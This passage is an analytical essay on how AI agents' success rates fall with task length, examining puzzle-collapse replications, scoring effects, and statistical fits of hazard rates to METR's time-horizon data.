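In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) argued that the collapse came from the design of the experiment. Listing a move takes about ten tokens, so the full solution takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks, which fits within the limit, and about 82,000 for 13, which does not. But most models failed before nine disks, well short of the limit. Lawsen acknowledged this and suggested that the models chose to stop early. In one replication, a model gave the start of the solution, then wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long.

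Shojaee and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper that the first wrong move in eight-disk puzzles typically came at around move 40. Neither a token limit nor a decision to abbreviate explains a mistake that early. They also removed puzzles with more than 12 disks. To check whether randomness caused the collapse, they ran DeepSeek-R1 again at a temperature of zero, which makes it always choose the most probable token. It then failed at eight disks. With random sampling, it had solved 18% of the eight-disk puzzles and failed completely at nine. Removing the randomness did not help, which means that many of the mistakes must be the model's most probable choices.

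The objection to River Crossing was stronger. Shojaee and colleagues had used a three-seat boat for all the larger puzzles, which made those with six or more pairs impossible to solve. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), the Spanish replication, reports that a two-seat boat can carry at most three pairs across, a three-seat boat at most five, and a boat with four or more seats any number. Shojaee and colleagues withdrew the impossible puzzles but noted that most models already failed at three pairs, which need only 11 crossings. When the replication tested only solvable puzzles, models reliably solved even large ones but still struggled with moderately difficult ones, so a bigger River Crossing puzzle is not always harder.

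Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether the models failed because they could not find a strategy. When the prompt included an algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes. They concluded that the models have trouble carrying out steps as well as devising them. The Tower of Hanoi result supports this, although the models probably knew that algorithm already. The Checker Jumping result is weaker evidence, because the supplied algorithm tries possible moves and backtracks from dead ends, so a model that follows it still has to search for the solution.

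Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy from a small number of trials. This shows that the models know the method, but writing a recursive program is different from carrying out 32,767 moves without a mistake. Which ability matters depends on the use. An agent that can run code does not need to list the moves itself, so failing to list them is weak evidence about its ability to do long software tasks.

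### How scoring can create a jump

Some of the apparent sharpness comes from all-or-nothing scoring. The next table shows a hypothetical model that gets each move of the Tower of Hanoi right 99% of the time. One column gives the model's chance of a perfect solution, and the last gives the average share of the solution it completes before its first mistake.

| Disks | Moves | Perfect solutions | Average share completed before a mistake |
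|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 85% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 74% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 56% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 36% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 19% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 10% |

The model is equally good at every move and has no difficulty limit, but its perfect solutions nearly disappear between six and nine disks. Partial credit declines much more slowly.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made the same argument about model size in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Researchers had reported that some abilities, such as multi-digit arithmetic, appear suddenly when language models reach a certain size. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that the jump in arithmetic largely disappeared when they counted the wrong tokens in each answer instead of requiring every token to be right. If an answer has 20 tokens and errors are independent, a model that gets each token right 80% of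 the time gives a perfect answer 1% of the time. Raising the accuracy per token to 90%, 95% and 99% raises the share of perfect answers to 12%, 36% and 82%.

This explains how steady improvement can produce a jump, but all-or-nothing scoring can still be appropriate, because a program that is 95% correct may be useless. Scoring also does not explain every sharp drop. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better than the hypothetical model at five disks and no better at eight, so something other than the scoring must have made its curve steeper.

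### Newer models and hard steps

Later studies still find steep declines in accuracy on puzzles. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine families of puzzles. They report that accuracy is high on easy puzzles but drops abruptly, often by more than 50%, as the puzzles get harder. They argue that accuracy would decline gradually if the models were genuinely reasoning, so an abrupt drop suggests pattern matching.

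Their definition of a threshold cannot support this conclusion, because they place it wherever accuracy falls fastest as the puzzle grows, and every declining curve has such a point. If accuracy were plotted against the number of disks, the hypothetical model above would have a threshold between six and seven, although its error rate never changes. Utsho and colleagues themselves note that small errors per move compound into a sharp collapse on this puzzle.

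In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) provide better evidence of a difficulty limit because they measured the error rate at each step. They gave models a complete strategy for Checker Jumping that requires no search, and asked for each move in a fresh context. Most steps had error rates near zero. But in the larger puzzles, OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5.2 each got a few steps wrong more than half the time. The usual mistake was to lose or add a checker when copying a long row of the same colour.

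These few steps determine whether the model can solve the puzzle. Voting cannot correct a step that the model usually gets wrong in the same way. With voting, o4-mini still solved some puzzles with 11 or 12 checkers of each colour, but it failed at 13. Voting worked on the Tower of Hanoi because no step was that hard. In Pushkin and Abbé's tests of up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any step.

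The limit also depended on the model, since different models found different steps hard, and on where the model started. In a puzzle with 15 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 got the hardest step right only half the time when it started there, but every time when it started two steps earlier and worked forwards. Pushkin and Abbé used this to build a method that combines predictions from several starting points whenever the votes disagree. With it, o4-mini solved 76% of the puzzles with 13 checkers of each colour, which take 195 moves, and GPT-5.2 solved 80% of those with 17, which take 323.

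Other limits have risen quickly with the newest models. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro solved none of the 200 test puzzles on any benchmark in April 2026. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 54% of a sample of 50 very hard Sudoku puzzles, all 50 hard Snowflake puzzles and 26% of 50 hard mazes. A difficulty limit applies to a particular model with a particular set-up, and is weak evidence of what later models will be able to do.

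### Limits that more resources can move

An agent can also hit a limit because it fills its context, reaches the maximum length of an answer, or uses up its budget of steps, tokens or money. These limits can be very sharp, and they can look like limits of skill in a chart of success by task length. A model that needs ten tokens per move and may write only 64,000 tokens cannot list more than 6,400 moves, however good it is at the puzzle.

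To tell a limit set by difficulty from one set by a resource, researchers can provide more of the resource and see whether the limit moves. Claude Opus 5.5 failed 23 of the 50 hard Sudoku puzzles, and in 14 of those failures it reached the cap on output tokens. A higher cap might turn some of those failures into successes, but the model could also keep searching without finding a solution. It used about 51,000 tokens per Sudoku puzzle on average, compared with 3,800 per Snowflake puzzle, which suggests that Sudoku took much more work.

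More resources do not help with every failure. The models in Apple's study had tokens left when they made their mistakes, and more votes did not help o4-mini with its hardest steps. In its original study, METR gave models enough computation for their performance to level off, so a larger budget would probably not have changed the horizons it measured much. This may not hold for newer agents on much longer tasks, since they can use far larger budgets.

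### Long tasks that are not harder

If difficulty sets the limit, success should depend on length only where longer tasks are also harder. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested this with 396 tasks in three fields, divided equally among four length ranges. Ten open-weight models attempted each task three times with each of two kinds of agent software, for a total of 23,392 runs. With the simpler software, the mean success rate fell from 76.3% on tasks of up to five minutes to 59.8% on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes and 50.5% on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours. It was 52.1% on longer tasks.

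The decline differed greatly between fields. These are average scores with partial credit for completed subtasks:

| Field | Up to 5 min | 5 to 30 min | 30 min to 2 h | 2 h or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls from an agent, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. People spend much of their time reading, which a language model does almost instantly. Human time is therefore the wrong measure for agents under both the difficulty account and the error-accumulation account. The difference in tool calls fits either account, because a task with fewer steps also offers fewer chances to make a mistake.

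Measured in human time, DeepSeek V3's success rate fell far more slowly than an exponential curve. It completed 92.9% of tasks of up to five minutes and 79.8% of tasks of two hours or more, which are at least 24 times as long. At a constant hazard rate per human minute, it would have completed at most 17% of the longer tasks. Khanal and colleagues conclude that reliability falls faster than independent errors would predict, but their comparison assumes that tasks of 30 minutes to two hours are about four times as long as tasks of up to five minutes. In human time, they are at least six times as long.

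They also take early failures as a sign that one error leads to another. On the shortest tasks, 1% of GLM-4.5 Air's runs ended before it completed the first subtask, compared with 25% on the longest. But errors have had little time to accumulate at the start of a task. Early failures are easier to explain if the longest tasks are harder from the beginning, or if their first subtasks are larger.

The study has weaknesses as a test of the effect of task length. The human times are estimates, and the researchers checked only a sample of them against the time they took themselves. They also capped the steps and input tokens per run, so those caps may have caused some of the failures on long tasks. The flat result for document processing includes partial credit, which hides some failures to finish.

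Which tasks are hard also depends on the model. On tasks of 30 minutes or more, Llama 3.3 70B completed 68% of the web research but 12% of the software engineering, while GLM-4.5 Air completed 50% of the web research and 77% of the software engineering. No single difficulty scale, whether based on human time or on item-response theory with one ability per model, can order these tasks correctly for both models.

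METR found similar gaps when it applied its method to other benchmarks. Longer competitive programming problems were much harder for AI, probably because they are also harder in other ways. But the length of a video had little effect on how well models answered questions about it. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR suspects that a question about a long video needs no more steps of reasoning than one about a short video. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not significantly predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it.

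METR excludes a benchmark from its main analysis if doubling task length divides the odds of success by less than 1.28 for more than half of the models. In the tests by Khanal and colleagues, the figure for DeepSeek V3 was at most 1.3 in all three fields, compared with an average of about 1.8 on METR's own tasks. A time horizon for a mixture of these fields would depend heavily on how many document tasks it contained.

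## Telling the mechanisms apart in METR's data

Independent errors, accumulating damage, imperfect recovery and difficulty limits can all make success fall gradually as tasks get longer, but they differ in how the hazard rate changes during a task. The rate should rise if errors lead to more errors, and fall if the start of a task is the riskiest part, perhaps because an agent that has understood the instructions and learned where things are in the files has less left to get wrong. Several analysts have therefore examined whether the hazard rate rises or falls in METR's data.

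### Weibull fits

Ord gave up the constant hazard rate because, in the Weibull curves that Hamilton fitted to METR's results in January 2026, the population shape κ was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone proves little, since the exponential is a special case of the Weibull and the Weibull therefore always fits at least as well. In February Ord concluded that agents' hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on".

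Hamilton and Ord summarize the models' κ values differently. Ord writes that they cluster around 0.6 and hardly changed as models improved, while the hazard rate shrank at all task lengths. Hamilton puts the leading models between 0.6 and 0.9, the range Zhao also quotes. A model at the top of that range hardly departs from the half-life hypothesis. At κ = 0.9, each doubling of task length lowers the hazard rate by only 7%, and the task length at 10% success is 31 times the length at 90% success. That ratio is 171 at κ = 0.6 and 22 for the exponential.

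The estimates for individual models are noisy. Claude Opus 4.5 had a long 50% time horizon but only an average 80% horizon, so Ord expected it to have a low κ, as humans do. But its κ was similar to those of other models. This puzzled Ord, who suspected that there was too little data on any one model.

The data do not favour the Weibull curve over METR's logistic one either. Hamilton found that each fitted better for seven language models, with the logistic slightly better overall. The choice of curve can affect whether the estimated hazard rises or falls. In all of Hamilton's Weibull fits, the hazard falls from the start. But when Zhao refitted the logistic curve to METR's original data, the slope β was above 1 for 15 of 32 models, which means that their fitted hazard rises before it falls. In the newer Time Horizon 1.1 data, β was above 1 for only one of 20 models.

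### The human curve

For humans, Hamilton found a κ of about 0.37, so each doubling of task length lowers the hazard rate by 35%. This κ and a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours predict a 22% success rate on 12-hour tasks, which is consistent with METR's data. Ord considers this an important difference between people and AI agents, and Hamilton suggested that people may be better at correcting their errors.

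But METR's human testers did not always try their hardest to finish. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) explains that the payment scheme encouraged testers to guess quickly or give up early so they could move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. Others seem to have lacked the right expertise, or stopped because they were bored or interrupted. METR paid for up to eight hours per task, so it would have expected a human horizon of about eight hours, and it considers the measured 1.5 hours artificially low.

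This could also make the human κ too low, depending on which tasks people gave up on. Suppose people had a constant hazard rate with a half-life of eight hours, but 30% of attempts at every length ended in a guess or an early exit. They would succeed on 69% of 15-minute tasks and 25% of 12-hour tasks. A Weibull curve through these two points has a κ of 0.34, although nobody became less likely to fail as the task went on. If people mostly gave up on long tasks, the true κ would instead be lower than the estimated 0.37.

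Two other features of the data probably lower the human κ. The data mix people with different abilities, as Ord pointed out, and METR checked that at least one person could complete each task. A suite that included long tasks beyond everyone's ability would have a steeper human curve. The value of 0.37 is therefore weak evidence that people recover from errors better than AI agents do.

### How mixing tasks produces a falling hazard

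Even a perfectly measured κ below 1 would not show that the hazard rate falls during a task. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard rate within each task, but its half-life is 10 minutes on half of the tasks at each length and 1,000 minutes on the other half.

| Task length | Success on tasks with a 10-minute half-life | Success on tasks with a 1,000-minute half-life | Success on all tasks | Overall hazard rate per minute |
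|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 min | 50% | 99% | 75% | 2.4% |
| 100 min | 0.1% | 93% | 47% | 0.08% |
| 1,000 min | almost 0% | 50% | 25% | 0.07% |

The overall hazard rate starts at 3.5% per minute and ends about 50 times lower, although it never changes within any task. At ten minutes, many of the remaining failures are on the risky tasks. By 100 minutes, the agent fails nearly all of the risky tasks, so the overall rate is the rate for the safe tasks. A Weibull curve through the success rates at 10 and 1,000 minutes has a κ of 0.34, lower than Hamilton's value for any current model.

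Demographers have long known this effect from mortality data. If a population contains frail and robust people, the frail die first, and the death rate among the survivors can fall even while each person's risk rises. Ord warned in 2025 that tasks might differ in this way, but he does not return to the point in his February post.

METR's tasks do seem to differ greatly. Kwa and colleagues write that tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in difficulty for models. They also found that models tend to complete the same tasks, with an average correlation of 0.73 between models. Some of this correlation must come from task length, since all models do worse on longer tasks.

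Zhao worked out exactly what a population curve implies about the hazard within tasks. The model assumes that all tasks have the same within-task shape k and that they differ only in how risky they are overall, with the same spread of risk at every length. Mixing such tasks can flatten the population curve but never steepen it. The within-task shape must therefore be at least as large as the population one:

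- Weibull population curve: k ≥ κ
- Log-logistic population curve: k ≥ β

The fitted κ sets no upper bound on k. A κ of 0.6 is compatible with a hazard that falls during each task (k = 0.6), stays constant (k = 1) or rises steeply (k = 3). The larger k is, the more the tasks must differ to produce the same curve. At the extreme, the agent always passes or always fails each task, as it would if difficulty limits were the only cause of failure. In one of Zhao's simulations, every task had a constant hazard rate, and the Weibull fit still gave a κ of 0.53.

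Better measurements of the population curve would not solve the problem as long as its shape parameter β stays below 1. A β reliably above 1 would be informative, because in Zhao's model it means that the hazard rises during a task. The estimates for o3 and GPT-5 in METR's original data are only slightly above 1, at 1.07 and 1.11, and Zhao gives no confidence intervals for them.

### What repeated runs add

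The success curve doesn't show how often repeated runs of the same task agree. At some task length, half of all runs succeed. If the agent always solves half of the tasks of that length and never solves the others, two runs of the same task both succeed 50% of the time. If each run is a coin toss, both succeed 25% of the time.

Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the agent either passed every run or failed every run. If each task's chance of success depended only on its length, and runs were independent, about 60% of the sets would have been unanimous. The prediction is this high because many tasks are much shorter or longer than an agent's horizon, so the agent would nearly always pass or nearly always fail them. Eight independent runs all agree 92% of the time if the chance of success is 99%, 43% if it is 90%, and less than 1% if it is 50%.

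Task length is therefore a poor guide to an agent's chance of success on any particular task. To fit the data, Nguyen and Fithian let tasks of the same length differ in difficulty and also needed an additional correlation between runs by the same agent on the same task. They explain that one number for a task's difficulty and one for an agent's ability do not fully describe how the agent and task interact. For example, an agent may be unusually good at a task that most agents of similar ability find hard.

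In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) also gave each task its own difficulty and drew separate success curves for a typical task and for the average over all tasks. The average curve is flatter because it mixes easy and hard tasks.

Accumulating errors can also produce unanimous runs, so unanimity alone does not favour difficulty limits. In the example with half-lives of 10 and 1,000 minutes, the agent completes 47% of 100-minute tasks. If every 100-minute task had this same chance, only about 1% of sets of eight runs would be unanimous. With the two half-lives, 78% would be unanimous, even though the agent fails only through independent errors at a constant rate within each task.

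### The shift test

Zhao found a way to estimate k from pairs of runs without knowing how much the tasks differ. If Z is the riskiness of a task relative to others, the chance that one run succeeds is

p = exp(−Z(t/s)^k)

The chance that two independent runs both succeed is p², which can be written as

p² = exp(−2Z(t/s)^k) = exp(−Z(2^(1/k)·t/s)^k)

This is the chance that a single run would succeed on a task 2^(1/k) times as long and equally risky for its length. The relationship holds for every value of Z, so it also holds for any mixture of tasks. The curve for two successes in two runs is therefore the ordinary success curve, shifted towards shorter tasks by a factor of 2^(1/k).

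With a constant hazard rate, for example, two runs of a task carry the same total risk as one run of a task twice as long. In the mixture with half-lives of 10 and 1,000 minutes, two runs both succeed on 62% of ten-minute tasks, exactly the single-run success rate for 20-minute tasks. The population hazard falls steeply here, but the shift correctly gives k = 1.

For a population curve with a β of 0.8, the test gives the following:

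| Within-task shape k | Shift between the curves | Two runs both succeed at the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.4 times | 33% |
| 1 | 2 times | 36% |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 43% |
| 4 | 1.2 times | 47% |
| Every task always or never solved | none | 50% |

The table does not include 25%, the rate if every task at the horizon had a 50% chance of success, because Zhao's model can produce a log-logistic curve only if tasks differ. The remaining range is narrow, so it takes many pairs of runs to distinguish a constant hazard from a rising one.

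GPT-5's results near its horizon give a rough example. It always passed about a third of the tasks, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on each run of a mixed task, two runs of the same task would both succeed about 42% of the time across all tasks, which is closest to the row for k = 2.

Zhao applied the test to all models with enough data, paying special attention to those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes. Runs launched at the same time may share a technical fault, which makes them agree more often and k look larger. The following estimates therefore use only pairs of runs from different batches. They are converted here from Zhao's values of 1/k, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

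| Model | k in the original data | k in the Time Horizon 1.1 data |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 2.7 (1.3 to 5.1) | – |
| o3 | 2.6 (1.3 to 5.8) | 2.2 (1.1 to 4.7) |
| GPT-5 | 3.3 (1.9 to 8.1) | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.4) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.3 (1.3 to 6.2) | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 4.1 (1.6 to 33) | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | – | 1.5 (0.84 to 2.7) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | – | 1.9 (1.04 to 3.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 1.8 (0.95 to 3.6) |

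In the original data, the whole interval lies above 1 for all five of these models, which is evidence of a rising hazard. The same is true of three of the five in the newer data. The two releases share 155 tasks and some runs, so the newer results do not independently confirm the original ones.

Zhao also varied which tasks were included and how they were weighted, which gave more than 600 combinations of model and analysis. None produced an interval entirely below 1. The repeated runs therefore provide no support for Ord's conclusion, though they don't prove that hazards never fall within tasks.

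Another analysis of the same data gives a similar result. Merlet Echavarría (2026), whose results Zhao cites, compared the task length at which one run succeeds half the time with the length at which four runs all succeed half the time. With a constant hazard rate, the first length would be four times the second. The ratio averaged about 2.3 across models in the original data and 2.4 in the newer data, which corresponds to a k of about 1.6.

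### Human-timed tasks

The evidence is much weaker when the analysis includes only tasks with usable human times and leaves out those whose times METR estimated. In the newer data, the number of leading models with intervals entirely above k = 1 falls from nine of ten with all pairs of runs to none with human-timed tasks only. In the original data, it falls from five of five to three of five.

Part of this may be a loss of precision, since a smaller set of tasks gives wider intervals. But the estimates also change. Across all models in the newer data, the median k is about 1.5 for the full set of tasks and 1.3 for the human-timed ones. For the tasks with estimated times, it is 1.0, though Zhao could include fewer models in that estimate.

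Both subsets therefore have a lower median k than the full set, which suggests combining them may produce some of the apparent rise. METR has the fewest human timings for its longest tasks. If those tasks are also harder for their recorded length, the combined success curve falls more steeply than the curve for either subset. A steeper curve reduces the shift between one success and two, so k looks larger. Zhao names errors in human times and the changing mix of tasks as possible explanations but could not establish either.

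Random errors in the human times would probably have the opposite effect. They blur the success curve, which increases the shift and makes k look smaller. When Zhao tried to remove these errors, the median k of the leading models in the newer data rose from 1.9 to 2.3, but the method overcorrects for some kinds of error.

### What the test assumes

The results depend on several assumptions that METR's data cannot verify:

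- Runs in different batches are independent, apart from being runs at the same task.
- The spread of riskiness among tasks is the same at every length.
- The population success curve is log-logistic.
- Neither the mix of task types nor METR's decisions about which tasks to run again distort the comparison.
- A task that takes a person one hour is like the first hour of a longer task.

Zhao shows that the hazard within tasks need not be exactly Weibull. If the average hazard rate never rises with length, the two curves must be at least a factor of two apart.

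Correlation between runs is a serious concern because comparing different batches does not remove correlation that all batches share. Bringing the leading models' estimates down to k = 1 would require a remaining correlation between runs of 0.57 to 0.77 in the original data and 0.26 to 0.65 in the newer data. These are large values, and Zhao found no clear sign of extra correlation within batches. But the check had at most a 13% chance of detecting a true excess correlation of 0.1, and for the leading models in the original data it could not rule out correlations large enough to explain the result.

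Assuming a log-logistic curve is probably less of a problem for these models. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's curve fits poorly mainly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The more flexible curves they fitted nearly coincide with METR's for the strongest models. But they let the spread of difficulty vary with task length, whereas Zhao's test requires it to stay the same.

Zhao also did not adjust the intervals for the large number of comparisons. The paper is a recent single-author preprint. Zhao reports personally checking the proofs and results, but says that AI assistants, mainly Claude, did much of the mathematical derivation, wrote and checked the code, and drafted the text. The central derivation, shown in the two equations above, is short enough to check by hand. The estimates deserve more caution because they depend on many decisions about how to select and group METR's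 runs.

### Compounding errors or faster-growing difficulty

Even if k is above 1, agents' errors need not compound. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks and k = 2. Doubling the length then multiplies the cumulative hazard by four, so the agent completes 0.9^4, or 66%, of two-hour tasks of the same relative riskiness.

One explanation is that the agent deteriorates as it works. It gets through the first hour of a two-hour task 90% of the time, as it does in a one-hour task. If it does, its chance of getting through the second hour is only 73%, perhaps because its context has filled with mistakes, as in the experiments on self-conditioning.

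The other is that a two-hour task is harder from the beginning. A larger program has more interacting parts, so every change to it may be riskier. The agent might then have a constant hazard rate throughout the task, with an 81% chance of getting through each hour. Its overall success rate would again be 66%, and repeated runs would give the same k.

METR records only whether the agent passed the whole task, so no statistical analysis of these results can separate the two explanations. The difference matters in practice because starting a fresh copy after an hour could help if the agent deteriorates, but if the longer task is harder throughout, the fresh copy would face the same difficulty.

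The distinction also affects what we can infer from k about sharp thresholds. If k described how one task becomes riskier as it gets longer, the estimates of 1.5 to 4.1 would mean that success on that task falls from 90% to 10% as its length increases by a factor of eight (for k = 1.5) to two (for k = 4.1). That drop is much sharper than under a constant hazard rate, where the same fall takes a factor of 22. METR's population curves could still decline gradually, over a factor of more than 200, because each task's drop would come at a different length.

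Reading the agents' transcripts gives some direct evidence about why they fail. Kwa and colleagues classified 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 from November 2023 and 32 by OpenAI's o1:

| Main cause of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Giving up too early | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong calculation or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
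| Other | 1 | 1 |

Of the failure categories, repeating a failed action is the most like an error that causes further errors. It accounted for 39% of GPT-4's failures but only 6% of o1's. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early, which could happen at any point in a task. The comparison is inexact because o1 failed on harder tasks, and both models are now old. The counts also cover only how runs ended, so they can't be used to calculate the hazard rate at different stages of a task.

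### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Zhao proposes observing the same task at several lengths. For example, researchers could take an eight-hour software task, define shorter versions that end after the first one, two and four hours of human work, and score the same agent over many runs of each version. In the two-hour example, an agent that deteriorates would complete the one-hour version 90% of the time, compared with 81% for an agent that finds the whole task harder.

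Every version starts with the same work, so differences between tasks could no longer be mistaken for a change in the hazard rate. Researchers would still need repeated runs, since each run yields only one success or failure. They would need about 130 runs of the one-hour version to distinguish a 90% success rate from 81% with reasonable confidence, even if they already knew the two-hour success rate exactly. METR typically has six or eight runs per task, though researchers could combine results from many tasks.

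Researchers could plant errors to help find out why the hazard rate changes, as well as to measure recovery. They could pause the agent after an hour, insert a known mistake into half of the runs, and let all of them continue. If the agent then made more new mistakes in unrelated parts of the work in those runs than in the others, that would be evidence of self-conditioning.

A further comparison could show whether the agent deteriorates or the second hour of the task is harder. Some runs would start at the one-hour point with correct work and an empty context, while others would continue from an equally correct first hour with their full history. If the fresh agents did better, the history would be the likely cause of the deterioration. If both groups failed equally often, and more often than in the first hour, the later work would be harder.

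Cutting a real task into shorter versions is difficult because unfinished work may contain a fault that the agent would have found later. The agent would then fail a test at the one-hour point even if it was on course to succeed. Researchers could instead save the agent's state at that point, let several copies continue to the end, and count how many succeed, but this would make each run several times more expensive. An agent that expects only an hour of work may also plan differently from one that expects eight.

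Serval and Sinha et al. avoided these problems by using artificial tasks, such as running totals and lists of records, that a program can score at every step. Their results show that a model's hazard rate can rise during a task, but not how much this contributes to failures on software tasks that take people hours, where an agent can run tests and fix its mistakes.

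## How the choice of curve changes the horizon

METR's data do not establish why agents fail partway through a task or what shape the success curve has. The shape matters most far from the 50% horizon. It determines how reliable an agent is on short tasks, how often it completes very long ones, and how much its horizon must grow before it can do a given job reliably.

### One horizon, four curves

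Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows four illustrative curves with this horizon, none of them fitted to Opus 4.6 or any other model. The Weibull curve with κ = 5 represents a sharp threshold.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on one-hour tasks | Success on 48-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 232 min | 10 min | 94% | 6% |
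| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 109 min | 0.6 min | 86% | 20% |
| Log-logistic, β = 0.8 | 127 min | 2.3 min | 88% | 25% |
| Weibull, κ = 5 | 574 min | 309 min | almost 100% | almost 0% |

Under the three gradual curves, the 80% horizon is between about two and four hours, but the 99% horizons differ by a factor of 17. In 20 one-hour tasks, the agent would fail on average about once under the exponential curve and about three times under the Weibull curve with κ = 0.6. But on 48-hour tasks, the exponential curve gives the lowest success rate of the three.

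A reliability ceiling would also shorten the 99% horizon. If the agent failed one task in 200 for reasons unrelated to length, the log-logistic curve's 99% horizon would drop from 2.3 minutes to about one minute.

METR does not publish 99% horizons, partly because they would require very short tasks, which are hard to design and to time reliably. It expects 99% horizons to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two trends resemble each other. This resemblance is weaker support than it seems, because the 80% horizon is not measured separately from the 50% horizon.

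### Failures on very easy tasks

In METR's March note on modelling assumptions, Alexander Barry tried eleven alternatives to the standard fit. They included a Weibull curve, curves with thicker tails, a logistic curve with the same slope for every model, and smoothing methods that assume no formula.

Barry's main concern was that the logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks. METR's fitting procedure heavily penalises a curve for any failure it rates as nearly impossible. One failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% adds as much to the penalty as ten failures on tasks with a predicted rate of 50%. Failures on very short tasks therefore flatten the fitted curve, which lowers the 80% horizon. For the strongest models, the flattening also raises the 50% horizon, because the suite has no tasks over 30 hours to constrain the far end of the curve.

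To see how much this matters, Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours, but its 50% horizon, the headline number, fell from 12 hours to nine even though the changed results were strictly better. The 50% horizons of other models hardly changed, probably because Opus 4.6's was closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks.

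Across the alternatives that Barry considers reasonable, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 35% and their 80% horizons rose by up to 100%. Most of the new estimates stayed within METR's wide confidence intervals.

Barry then tested each method's predictions by leaving out one family of tasks at a time, fitting the curve to the rest, and comparing its predictions with the results on the omitted family. The logistic curve with a shared slope had the lowest error on both of his measures. The Weibull curve, METR's standard logistic and one of the smoothing methods all came close, so the test does not show which shape is right.

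It does suggest that METR has too little data to estimate a separate slope for each model, though the models' true slopes may still differ. With the shared slope, every model's 80% horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon, so the two trends must match exactly.

### Noisy task lengths and a few influential tasks

Errors in human times also affect the fit. The longest recorded times are likely to be too long, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its human testers happened to be slow. This inflates the 50% horizons of the best models. Errors in the other times tend to lower the 80% horizon, because when a hard task's recorded time is too short, a model that fails it appears to have failed an easy task.

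Barry estimated the size of the problem in two ways. He first capped every task at eight hours, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by 10 to 15%. He also added more noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by about a third. The method is very uncertain, because adding as much noise as the data already contain sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

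The table gives some of Barry's results for Opus 4.6. Values marked "about" are worked back from the percentage changes in his note.

| Analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Standard logistic | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| Shared slope | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min |
| Standard logistic, private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min |
| Standard logistic, corrected for noise | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
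| Shared slope, corrected for noise | 7 h 51 min | 1 h 30 min |
| Weibull, corrected for noise | 6 h 49 min | 1 h 14 min |
| Standard logistic, private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

With all tasks included, the three corrected 50% horizons lie within about an hour of one another. Some of the apparent disagreement between curves may therefore come from errors in task length.

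A few tasks can substantially change a model's horizon. About 15% of the suite is public, including all five RE-Bench tasks. Leaving out the public tasks changes most models' 50% horizons by no more than 10%, but it lowers Claude Opus 4.6's by 40%. Four RE-Bench tasks account for most of the difference. Opus 4.5 passed them in 0 to 50% of runs, and Opus 4.6 in 86 to 100%.

Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. In RE-Bench tasks, the agent has to optimise something, such as a program's speed, and Opus 4.6 is unusually good at this. The high scores therefore seem genuine, but they also show that a different selection of tasks could have produced a much lower horizon. Barry considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

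Errors that affect all human times in the same direction are harder to detect. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for random uncertainty in the human times widens the horizons' confidence intervals by only 14%, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The growth rate would stay the same unless the error varied with task length. The error might vary this way if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest testers. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short for an ordinary professional, and horizons would have grown faster than METR's chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this with public data.

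### Typical tasks and random tasks

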